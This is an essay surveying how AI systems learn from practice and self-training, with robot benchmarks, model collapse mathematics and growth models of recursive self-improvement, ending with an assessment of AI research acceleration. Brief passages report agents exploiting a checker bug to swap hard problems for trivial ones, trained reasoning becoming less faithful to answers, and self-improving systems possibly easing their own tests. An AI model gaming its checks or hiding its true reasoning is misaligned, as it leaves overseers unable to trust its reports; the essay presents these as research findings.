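People keep their clearest lead in physical skill. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis had nine leading language models control a simulated humanoid robot by writing code, while separate software kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. All nine steered the robot through a warehouse without moving a package. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in the rack. The models that lifted a box did so by pressing it between the robot's palms, and never closed its fingers.

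General models that write code are not the best robot controllers, but better software can help them a lot. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve had GPT-6 or a related Astra model stand three bottles upright. New control software, which let the model send several commands without waiting for another reply, raised its success from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A person needs a few seconds, even though the brain's components are slower than the machine's.

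Luo and colleagues explain why robots can't solve this problem simply by practising more. Each attempt takes robot time and wears the machine, and someone may have to put the objects back afterwards. If a sensor records a failed grasp as a success, training reinforces the mistake. Restoring an earlier version of the software doesn't undo physical damage, such as a broken plate. Studies in which robots collected their own extra data have often found modest gains that level off, and sometimes a drop in performance.

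Toddlers also need many tries to learn to walk. The psychologist Karen Adolph and colleagues found that children between 12 and 19 months took about 2,400 steps and fell 17 times an hour during free play. At six active hours a day, that would be more than 400,000 steps a month. A well-known robot study from 2016 used tens of thousands of grasps, so the child's advantage may lie less in needing few tries than in being able to make so many. A toddler gets up unaided, usually knows when something has gone wrong, and heals after minor injuries.

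### Deep faults or unfinished engineering?

Chollet's foundation sees these weaknesses as signs of a basic fault. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback on their answers, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. To show how far the models' prior knowledge extends, it describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 used the colour code of the ARC puzzles in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the puzzles or the code.

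The contrast with people is too sharp. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, few people could work out which cards to turn over to test an abstract rule about letters and numbers, but most can solve a problem of the same form when the rule is about who may drink beer. People also rely on familiar material when they reason, though perhaps less than machines do. In the spring, the paper also described highly efficient adaptation leading to new paradigms as well out of reach. Machines achieved that adaptation within months, at least in small games with fixed rules, but the new paradigms have not yet appeared. Faisal reports that the foundation plans a fourth test for early 2027, which will focus on inventing ideas instead of applying known ones.

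On the other reading, machines need only more of the computing and data they already get. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together, these multiply "effective compute" by about 11 a year, which they round down to 10. They think developers may make up for a shortage of good text by training on data that AI systems generate as they act, in simulations and in the real world.

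None of those three factors measures sample efficiency. An algorithm that needs a third of the computing may still need just as many examples. But more computing can sometimes make up for limited experience, as in the BabyLM results and in the ARC games, where a model can do extensive computing before each move. Good design can too. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data in about four hours on one chip, that solved 76% of the original public puzzles. It solved only 17% of the second set, so this efficient network worked well only on a narrow range of puzzles.

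Evidence from 2026 favours the engineering view for unfamiliar games, where the change took six months. It gives that view much less support for physical skill and for lasting learning, where the methods that succeeded leave the network unchanged.

A machine may overtake people even if it learns less from each try. Suppose it needs 1,000 times as many tries as a person to learn something, but runs 100 copies that each practise 100 times as fast and pool what they learn. It would still learn ten times sooner than the person, provided that each try costs almost nothing and the machine can tell whether it worked. But if a disease has only twelve known patients, running faster doesn't provide more cases to learn from, so whoever learns more from each case keeps the advantage.

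## How far can a machine get by teaching itself?

Where attempts take few resources and are easy to check, practice can replace human teaching altogether. The best-known case is DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, which learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go from the rules alone. It repeats a four-step loop: set a task, attempt it, check the result and update the network.

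AlphaZero sets its own tasks by playing against itself, so its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. For each position, its neural network gives a probability for every legal move and a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result. Both are random at the start. To choose a move, the program runs 800 simulations, each of which follows promising moves further into the game and uses the network to judge where they lead. This search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. When the game ends, the rules settle who has won, and training adjusts the network to reduce

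error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The formula leaves out a small term that stops the weights from growing. The actual result is z and the predicted one is v, so the squared term trains the network to judge positions. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the share of the simulations that chose it. The sum over moves trains the network to guess immediately what the search needed 800 simulations to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds even better moves.

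David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Science* in 2018 that AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. After four hours it was stronger than Stockfish, then the leading chess program. In a match of 1,000 games, the final version won 155 and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it won by judging positions better.

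### Checked answers as lessons

A language model can follow the same loop if someone supplies problems with known answers. In STaR, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model writes out its reasoning for each problem. Software discards every attempt that ends in a wrong answer, the model trains on the rest, and the improved model tries again. A model with 6 billion parameters learned to answer common-sense questions about as well as one 30 times its size. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this recipe the backbone of self-training for reasoning.

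STaR learns nothing from failed attempts. Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses them too. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the verifier gives each a score r of 1 or 0. A common method then compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

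The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way in early 2025, without showing it any worked solutions. Its score on the AIME, an American contest for strong school mathematicians, rose from about 16% to more than 70%. The training took roughly 100,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on 512 chips. On a smaller scale, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 17,000 problems. Its score on 120 AIME problems rose from 10% to 19%, and on an easier set from 71% to 84%.

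A verifier that checks only the answer will also reward bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) examined 40 kinds of task. On 19 of them, the model's written reasoning had less influence on its answer after training than before. On 17, a separate checker became less able to reach the same answer reliably from the reasoning. People who want to supervise a model by reading its reasoning therefore can't assume that better answers come with more trustworthy explanations.

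### Problems that nobody wrote

People still have to collect the problems and answers for this kind of training. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed that step by using one model as both proposer and solver, and the programming language Python as the checker. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For example, a program that sorts a list and drops the smallest number turns 3, 1, 2 into 2, 3. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write the program from examples of what it does. Python can check all three kinds of answer by running code.

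A proposer might keep setting trivial or impossible tasks, so its reward depends on how often the solver succeeds. The solver tries each task several times. If it succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that the reward is zero when the solver always or never succeeds. The reward is 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts and 0.5 for one solved half the time. The proposer therefore does best by setting tasks that the solver can solve, but only rarely.

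The resulting model scored an average of 1.8 points higher across programming and mathematics than earlier models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems. It practised only on programming tasks, yet its mathematics score rose by 10.9 points, or 15.2 when it started from a model specialised in programming. Expert programming models trained with ordinary verifier rewards had gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Larger models gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

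The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice stage. Unlike AlphaZero, which started from random numbers, every version of Absolute Zero started from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text and code. The experiment is good evidence that such a model can build on what it learned from people without more problems written by them. Nobody has yet shown that a general reasoner could start from nothing. One version, based on Meta's Llama, occasionally wrote reasoning worrying enough that Zhao and colleagues called for research on safer ways to train such systems.

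### Why practice adds anything

A system can learn from data it made itself without breaking any law of information theory, as Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) explain in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. Computation can't create information about the outside world, but it can uncover what existing information implies. For example, the rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but no one can find those moves just by reading the rules.

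Searching for such consequences is worthwhile because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. A model can therefore make many attempts, most of them wrong, and use a quick check to pick out the good ones.

Training then lets the model reach good answers in fewer attempts. If a model solves a kind of problem once in 100 attempts and training raises this to once in two, it needs an average of two attempts per solution instead of 100. The computing this saves can go toward harder problems, and their solutions become the next training data.

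### New abilities or steadier ones?

A model that goes from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to once in two could already solve it occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a long dispute by arguing that training with a verifier does little more than make such successes more frequent. It compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the "base" models, which had not had this training, caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

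Two invented problems show how this can happen. A base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises its success on A to 90% but makes its approach so uniform that it never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the model's average success rate rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only A.

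Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read some of the reasoning themselves. A base model had solved 25 of the hardest questions in one set of school mathematics problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. They also found that a model could go beyond its old limits by learning from the written reasoning of a stronger model, a method called distillation.

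Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit to the formula for the advantage. If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems just beyond the model's reach are therefore useless for practice. The researchers had a teacher supply worked reasoning for about 20 such problems in each of three rounds, with ordinary practice in between. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose 9.8 points above the base models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point. The limit can therefore be raised, but doing so took a teacher's help, much as Yue and colleagues found with distillation.

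Zhang and colleagues found more support for the original claim. They let a base model write its own answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token. They replaced only about 4% of tokens this way, yet recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35%. The base model evidently had most of the skill but lacked a few decisions about how to use it. But those decisions had large effects, because each one influenced everything the model wrote afterwards, and the answers nearly doubled in length.

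Others hold that reinforcement learning does create skills. One 2025 paper, cited in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), argues that models learn new skills by combining old ones, much as someone who can compute f(x) and g(x) might learn to compute f(g(x)).

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random typing would produce a correct solution. On long tasks, reliability and ability are hard to tell apart. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99.9% per step, it will finish nine times out of ten. The base model could already do every step, but its users would probably never have seen it complete the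 task.

Yue and colleagues are therefore probably right that, in the models they tested, most of the skill came from earlier training. But they tested small models on short problems, so their results are weak evidence about how far practice can extend the length of tasks a model can complete. They also thought new abilities might come from longer training and from practice in which a model acts over many turns.

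### Copies of copies

A verifier gives the model information it did not have. Without a verifier or another outside source, training a model on its own output tends to make it worse. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study in *Nature* by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, in which models that learned repeatedly from their own output lost the rare cases and then degenerated. Researchers call this model collapse.

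A bell curve is enough to show the effect. Start with a normal distribution with variance σ² and draw 100 samples. Fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Then throw away the samples, draw 100 more from the new curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. That mean lies at the centre of these particular samples, so the distances come out slightly too small. With n samples, the variance shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/n per round. After 100 rounds of 100 samples, it is

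σ² × (1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37σ²

Only about 37% of the variance remains on average. A typical run keeps less, about 13%, because a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. Larger samples slow the loss. With 10,000 per round, about 99% of the variance would remain. Zenil and colleagues derive the same factor for the diversity of data that fall into categories, such as words.

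Real data change the result completely. Suppose that a share α of the samples in each round are new measurements from the original distribution. In the long run, the average share of the variance that goes missing is then

1 ÷ (nα(2 − α) + 1 − α)

With no real samples, all the variance eventually disappears. With ten real samples in every 100, only 5% is lost. Even one real sample in every 100 limits the loss to about a third, however many rounds follow.

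The share of real data can even shrink towards zero without making decay inevitable. Zenil and colleagues analyse a model that closes part of the remaining gap between itself and the real distribution in each round. If it closes a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the sum of these fractions grows without limit and the original error shrinks to zero. If it closes only a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, the sum is finite and half of the error remains. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which larger and larger samples can remove. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier version of Zenil's argument as claiming that a vanishing share of outside data had to lead to decay. In the current version, Zenil and colleagues reject that claim as too strong.

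### When a closed system can keep learning

In a 2024 position paper, Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind asked what an agent would need in order to keep improving without any outside input. Chen and colleagues summarise his three conditions:

1. The feedback must be informative enough and must match the real goal.
2. The agent's experience must cover enough ground.
3. The agent must have enough capacity to learn what the experience offers.

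AlphaZero meets all three conditions in chess. The rules always give the correct result, self-play with some random variation covers many kinds of position, and the network is large enough to learn from them. A model that grades its own essays is likely to fail the feedback condition, because it may reward the same faults it tends to produce. A proposer that keeps setting one kind of puzzle fails the coverage condition.

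Zenil and colleagues make a more formal argument about feedback. Suppose a model with output distribution Q trains a successor with distribution R, and the successor's only goal is to imitate it. The successor's average error is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the model's output, which the successor can't change. D measures how far R is from Q, and it is zero only when they are identical. The best successor is therefore an exact copy. Any other successor will differ from its predecessor, but nothing in the training makes that difference an improvement. Zenil and colleagues conclude that a self-improving system must propose explicit mechanisms, such as programs, equations or causal models, and test them against something it does not control. They call this symbolic model synthesis.

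They illustrated the argument with 48 hidden rules, each of which generated a string of zeros and ones. A program saw eight digits, picked a rule that fitted them, and added a digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, it predicted the rest of the string with 54% accuracy, little better than a coin toss. Its accuracy reached 99% when it received true digits from random positions, and 100% when it could request the digits it was least sure of. In all three cases, the program's rule agreed perfectly with the evidence it had accepted, so that agreement could not show whether it was learning anything.

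The mathematics assumes a learner that only imitates and a real distribution that stays fixed. The result on loss of diversity also assumes a finite set of outcomes. Zenil and colleagues say that real training is more complicated and that they have not proved self-improvement impossible. They also allow exceptions. A game program can learn entirely from its own games because the rules stay fixed. A proof checker can reject a false proof however confident the model is, and a computer can measure whether new code runs faster. Experiments also provide an outside test. They would also accept a neural network that built and tested mechanisms internally. They no longer count systems such as Fable and Astra as purely statistical language models.

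The argument has so many exceptions that it mainly rules out improvement by self-imitation, and Chen and colleagues point out that no practical system has to rely on that. Zenil and colleagues raise a harder problem for systems meant to improve across many fields. Such a system would sometimes have to revise its own tests, and it might make them easier to pass without becoming more capable.

### Which feedback to trust

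Chen and colleagues rank four kinds of feedback, from the most reliable to the least:

| Feedback | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | Proof checker | Works only where people can state the goal exactly |
| Running the work | Software tests | Faulty work can pass |
| Learned judge | A model that grades essays | Limited by the judge's own ability |
| The model's own signals | Confidence in an answer | Can reward confident mistakes |

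Further down the table, the feedback becomes less reliable but can cover a wider range of tasks. Chen and colleagues found that self-improvement was strongest where the feedback was most reliable, though they call this a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Their collection favours recent work, with 74% of the papers dating from 2026.

Feedback that is accurate enough for training on easy problems can be too inaccurate for hard ones, from which the model has the most to learn. Suppose a learned judge accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones. On problems that the model solves half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. On problems that it solves 1% of the time, only 17% are, so a model trained on the accepted answers would learn mostly from mistakes.

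A model's own signals are weaker still. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount they changed each round fell by 55%, and they mostly reworded their work. A single outside check in the third round led them to make larger changes again. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) also reports that such loops usually level off after a few rounds. Using another model as the judge may not help much if the two are closely related. Zenil and colleagues tested 26 models on simple number sequences and found that models from the same family tended to make more similar errors, though they call this result exploratory.

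Even the best feedback doesn't guarantee progress. A proof checker can contain a bug, such as the one that let the agents swap hard problems for trivial ones. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which models practised programming with a genuine test of success. The models' scores rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier self did not prevent the collapse.

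### What practice can replace

Self-learning is most promising for skills that a computer can check, including games, formal mathematics and much of programming. Genewein and colleagues mention a recent project in which AI moved a program of 500,000 lines from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In another, AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs. In both cases a computer can run the result to see whether it works. In fields like these, a machine can overtake people even if it needs more examples than they do to learn, as AlphaZero did with its 44 million games.

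Practice can also produce abstractions, which Neil Lawrence suspects machines with wide channels might never need. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at DeepMind, working with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, examined AlphaZero's network. They found that it had learned to represent many concepts human players use, such as king safety, although it had trained without any human games. But people had already defined the squares, pieces and rules of chess, so the result leaves open whether a machine could form basic concepts from the physical world, which is where Lerchner places the abstraction barrier.

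Self-learning has not yet closed the gap in physical skill. By the criteria in Chen and colleagues' ranking, robots rarely have a check as easy to run and as dependable as a software test. Simulated practice helps only to the extent that the simulator behaves like the real world.

Self-teaching has also not solved continual learning. Models that learn on the job still rely mostly on their own notes, which may not be very useful. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which procedures written by people raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain.

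The gap is also hard to close in work that depends on judgement, because the quality of a decision may not be clear for years, if ever. In one benchmark that Chen and colleagues describe, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated. The models consistently rated the proposals as sounder than the reviewers did. A model trained on its own ratings would get no signal that they were too high.

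## Would self-improvement speed up or run down?

A model that learns by practice gets better at its tasks, but people still design the way it learns. An AI system that could also improve how it learns might make each improvement easier than the last. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote the classic statement of this idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He wrote that such a machine "could design even better machines" and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) quotes the passage and disputes its conclusion.

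The argument needs three premises:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Each better machine could bring about a further improvement at least as large and as quick as the last.

Good stated only the first two. They imply that the machine could design better machines than people can, but they don't imply an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 1.5, and each later gain is half the one before. The next two machines score 1.75 and 1.875, and no machine ever reaches 2, even though each is better than the one that designed it.

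### Two forces in one formula

Economists have a simple growth model for this problem. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it:

growth rate of A = c × R^a × A^(−b)

The constant c sets the overall pace. The exponent a measures how much extra effort helps, and it is usually below 1 because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress 52% faster. The exponent b measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. If b is 0.5, each doubling of A slows further progress by 29%.

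As long as people do the research, R grows only when companies hire, and progress slows down if they stop. If AI systems do all of it, better software itself adds researchers, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. R then grows in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(a − b)

Progress accelerates if a is greater than b and slows down if b is greater. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last. If b is 0.8 instead, each takes about 15% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

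| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 years | 20 years |
| Next ten doublings | 3.7 years | 81 years |
| All later doublings | 3.7 years | no end |

The accelerating case is hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity after a finite time, here about 15 years. No real process can do that, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow such growth long before then and bend the curve into an S. They say nobody knows when this would happen in AI research.

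Even in the accelerating case, progress speeds up fairly gently, because a is only slightly larger than b. How dramatic the speed-up would be depends on both the exponents and how long the first doubling takes.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then race far ahead. Defenders of the idea have a very large gain in mind. David Chalmers, another philosopher, considers for example a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

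With steady exponential growth of 2% per year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even a quantity that doubles every two years needs twenty. Growth in Bostrom's 2014 model is hyperbolic, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks that anyone who predicts growth like this needs very strong evidence, because growth that looks hyperbolic often levels off. For example, in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the world's population and calculated that it would become infinite in 2026, but the actual figure is a little over eight billion.

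The population forecast is a good warning against extending a curve too far, but it gives no reason to expect AI to level off at any particular point, such as the human level.

Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Thorstad doesn't think AI researchers would escape this, because the remaining ideas would be harder to find no matter who was looking.

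Thorstad is probably right, but this shows only that b is greater than zero, which the growth model already assumes. As he acknowledges, many arguments for an explosion allow for falling research productivity, on the grounds that the number of researchers would grow fast enough to make up for it.

His example of computer chips can even support the other side. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that between 1971 and 2014 it took 18 times as much research effort to keep this up. Over those 43 years there were about 21.5 doublings in transistors and only 4.2 in research effort. Since the growth rate stayed the same, the extra effort must have just offset the extra difficulty:

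4.2 × a = 21.5 × b, so a ÷ b ≈ 5

Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors. If chips had been able to do the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the researchers, Moore's law would have sped up. Chips couldn't do the research, and better chips also required new factories, but the example shows that *a* can be well above *b* even when research becomes much harder.

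Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, as Amdahl's law implies. Some parts of AI software, such as search algorithms, may have little room left for improvement because computer scientists have worked on them for decades. Physical resources are another constraint, because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

A software explosion could avoid some of the wait for factories by using existing chips. Software gains would still have a limit, since even the best program must read every item on a list to sort it. Thorstad's objections make a strong case that an explosion would end, but a weaker one that it couldn't start. An explosion that ended after a thousandfold gain could still have enormous effects.

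### Davidson's estimate

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, addressed several of these objections in a 2025 model of a software explosion. Their model includes diminishing returns and an eventual limit on how good software can get. They ran it many times with different values for three uncertain quantities: how much full automation would speed up progress at first, the ratio of a to b, and the distance to the limit.

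They put the initial speed-up between 2 and 32 times and the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, the value used in the accelerating case above. They concluded that there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten.

If software efficiency triples every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it doubles in about 7.6 months. An initial eightfold speed-up would cut this to less than a month. In the accelerating case, efficiency would then grow a thousandfold in about seven months instead of several years.

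The ratio is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for some other kinds of software, with wide margins of error. Because these estimates fall on both sides of 1, they don't show whether AI research would speed up. Davidson and Houlden's percentages usefully show what follows from their assumptions, but those assumptions are largely judgement calls.

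### Can researchers stand in for chips?

Another weakness of the growth model is that it counts only researchers as research effort, although AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had 100 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might have to wait their turn to use them.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can take the place of another. A common formula for combining computing power K and researchers L, when both matter equally at the start, is

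effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The table shows what happens when the number of researchers grows 100-fold and computing power stays the same.

| σ | Research effort grows by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 |

If σ is above 1, large numbers of AI researchers can make up for scarce chips. If it is below 1, the supply of chips caps the research effort, no matter how many researchers there are.

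In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They used two methods to look at how the companies' mix of computing power and staff changed as the price of computing fell relative to wages, and got opposite answers.

One estimate is based on all the computing power that the companies used for research. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, which gave a σ of about 2.6. The other estimate is based on the number of experiments a company could run, assuming that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models of the day. The number of experiments per researcher hardly responded to price, so σ came out near zero.

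The two versions can disagree because leading models grew faster than computing became cheaper. If the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was while leading models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment on the scale of a leading model costs ten times as much as before. The same purchases can therefore look like a response to falling prices in one version and to rising prices in the other.

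The underlying dispute is whether small experiments reveal what will work in large models. If they do, many AI researchers could learn a lot from a fixed stock of chips. But if ideas often work in small models and fail in large ones, the researchers would soon have to wait for more computing power. Better researchers might get more out of small experiments, but ten years of data from four companies isn't enough to tell how much more.

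### The time between generations

An improvement also takes time to have an effect. A company has to train the next model, test it and put it to work before it can speed up anything. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds this delay to a growth model. He works with a number much like the one that epidemiologists use for diseases, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one other:

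R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

Here σ has a different meaning and measures how quickly further progress gets harder. The variable a is the gain in research productivity from better AI, and χ is the share of that gain that survives the development process. Some of the gain is lost when a good idea fails a flawed test, waits too long for review or never reaches the next model. The effects of small improvements grow from one generation to the next if R_AI is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

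In the simple growth model, b corresponds to σ and none of the gain is lost, so R_AI is a ÷ b, which is 1.2 in the accelerating case. If a fifth of the gain were lost, R_AI would fall to 0.96 and self-improvement would run down.

The delay doesn't change whether R_AI is above or below 1, but it limits how fast improvements can build on each other. Suppose R_AI is 1.2 and each cycle takes six months. A company can speed up its research with more chips and staff, but the extra benefit from an improvement can't grow by more than 20% per cycle, so it would take almost two years to double.

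Anthropic has decided to lengthen this delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. In Burtsev's model, adding 14 days to a six-month cycle lowers the maximum rate of amplification by only about 7%, while adding 90 days lowers it by a third. A 14-day wait would matter more if cycles became much shorter, and would halve the maximum rate if a cycle took two weeks.

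Burtsev also shows how self-improvement could take off and then run down. In his main example, capability starts at 0 and can't exceed 1, and progress becomes harder as it approaches that limit:

σ = 2 ÷ (1 − capability)

He places AGI at a capability of 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If the gain that gets through (χ × a) stays at 5, R_AI starts at 2.5 and is still 1.25 at AGI, but it falls below 1 at 0.6. The amplification would then stop between AGI and superintelligence, though ordinary research could continue. These numbers only illustrate the pattern, and a new approach to AI could move the limit.

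Companies also learn from one another. If each of two companies has an R_AI of 0.7 from its own improvements, neither could sustain a self-amplifying process alone. But if each also gets 0.4 from the other's improvements, the total is 1.1 and the industry as a whole can sustain one. This makes it harder for any single company to stop the process by slowing down.

Fast progress alone therefore doesn't show that R_AI is above 1, since a company can also speed up by spending more. And a system whose R_AI has just passed 1 may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

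### Why 80% of the code isn't a fivefold speed-up

AI companies often cite how much of their code AI now writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Suppose an engineer used to spend 40% of the week writing code, and Claude now writes 80% of that code without taking any of the engineer's time. This saves 32% of the week, so the engineer works about 1.5 times as fast, or less if the code needs careful checking. We therefore can't conclude that Anthropic's research goes five or eight times faster.

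Lines of code also measure quantity, not value. Thomas Kwa of METR analysed the eightfold figure, and a commenter on his post explained why it can't reflect eight times as much of the same work. If coding used to take half of everyone's time and every project still needs the same mix of coding and other tasks, even instant coding can only double the output. An eightfold rise suggests that engineers now produce a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Some of it is useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

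Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. In one experiment, a weak model supervised a stronger one, and the aim was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model would have reached if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

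This weakness matters because a fully automatic loop would have to decide for itself what counts as progress. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems that improve against a fixed outside test from open-ended ones that can also change the test. Nearly all of the research they surveyed is on the fixed-test kind. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. That makes a large speed-up plausible even if people continue to set the direction, though they would then become the bottleneck.

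### What METR found at Anthropic

Direct measurements of the pace of progress are better evidence. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR had access to Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

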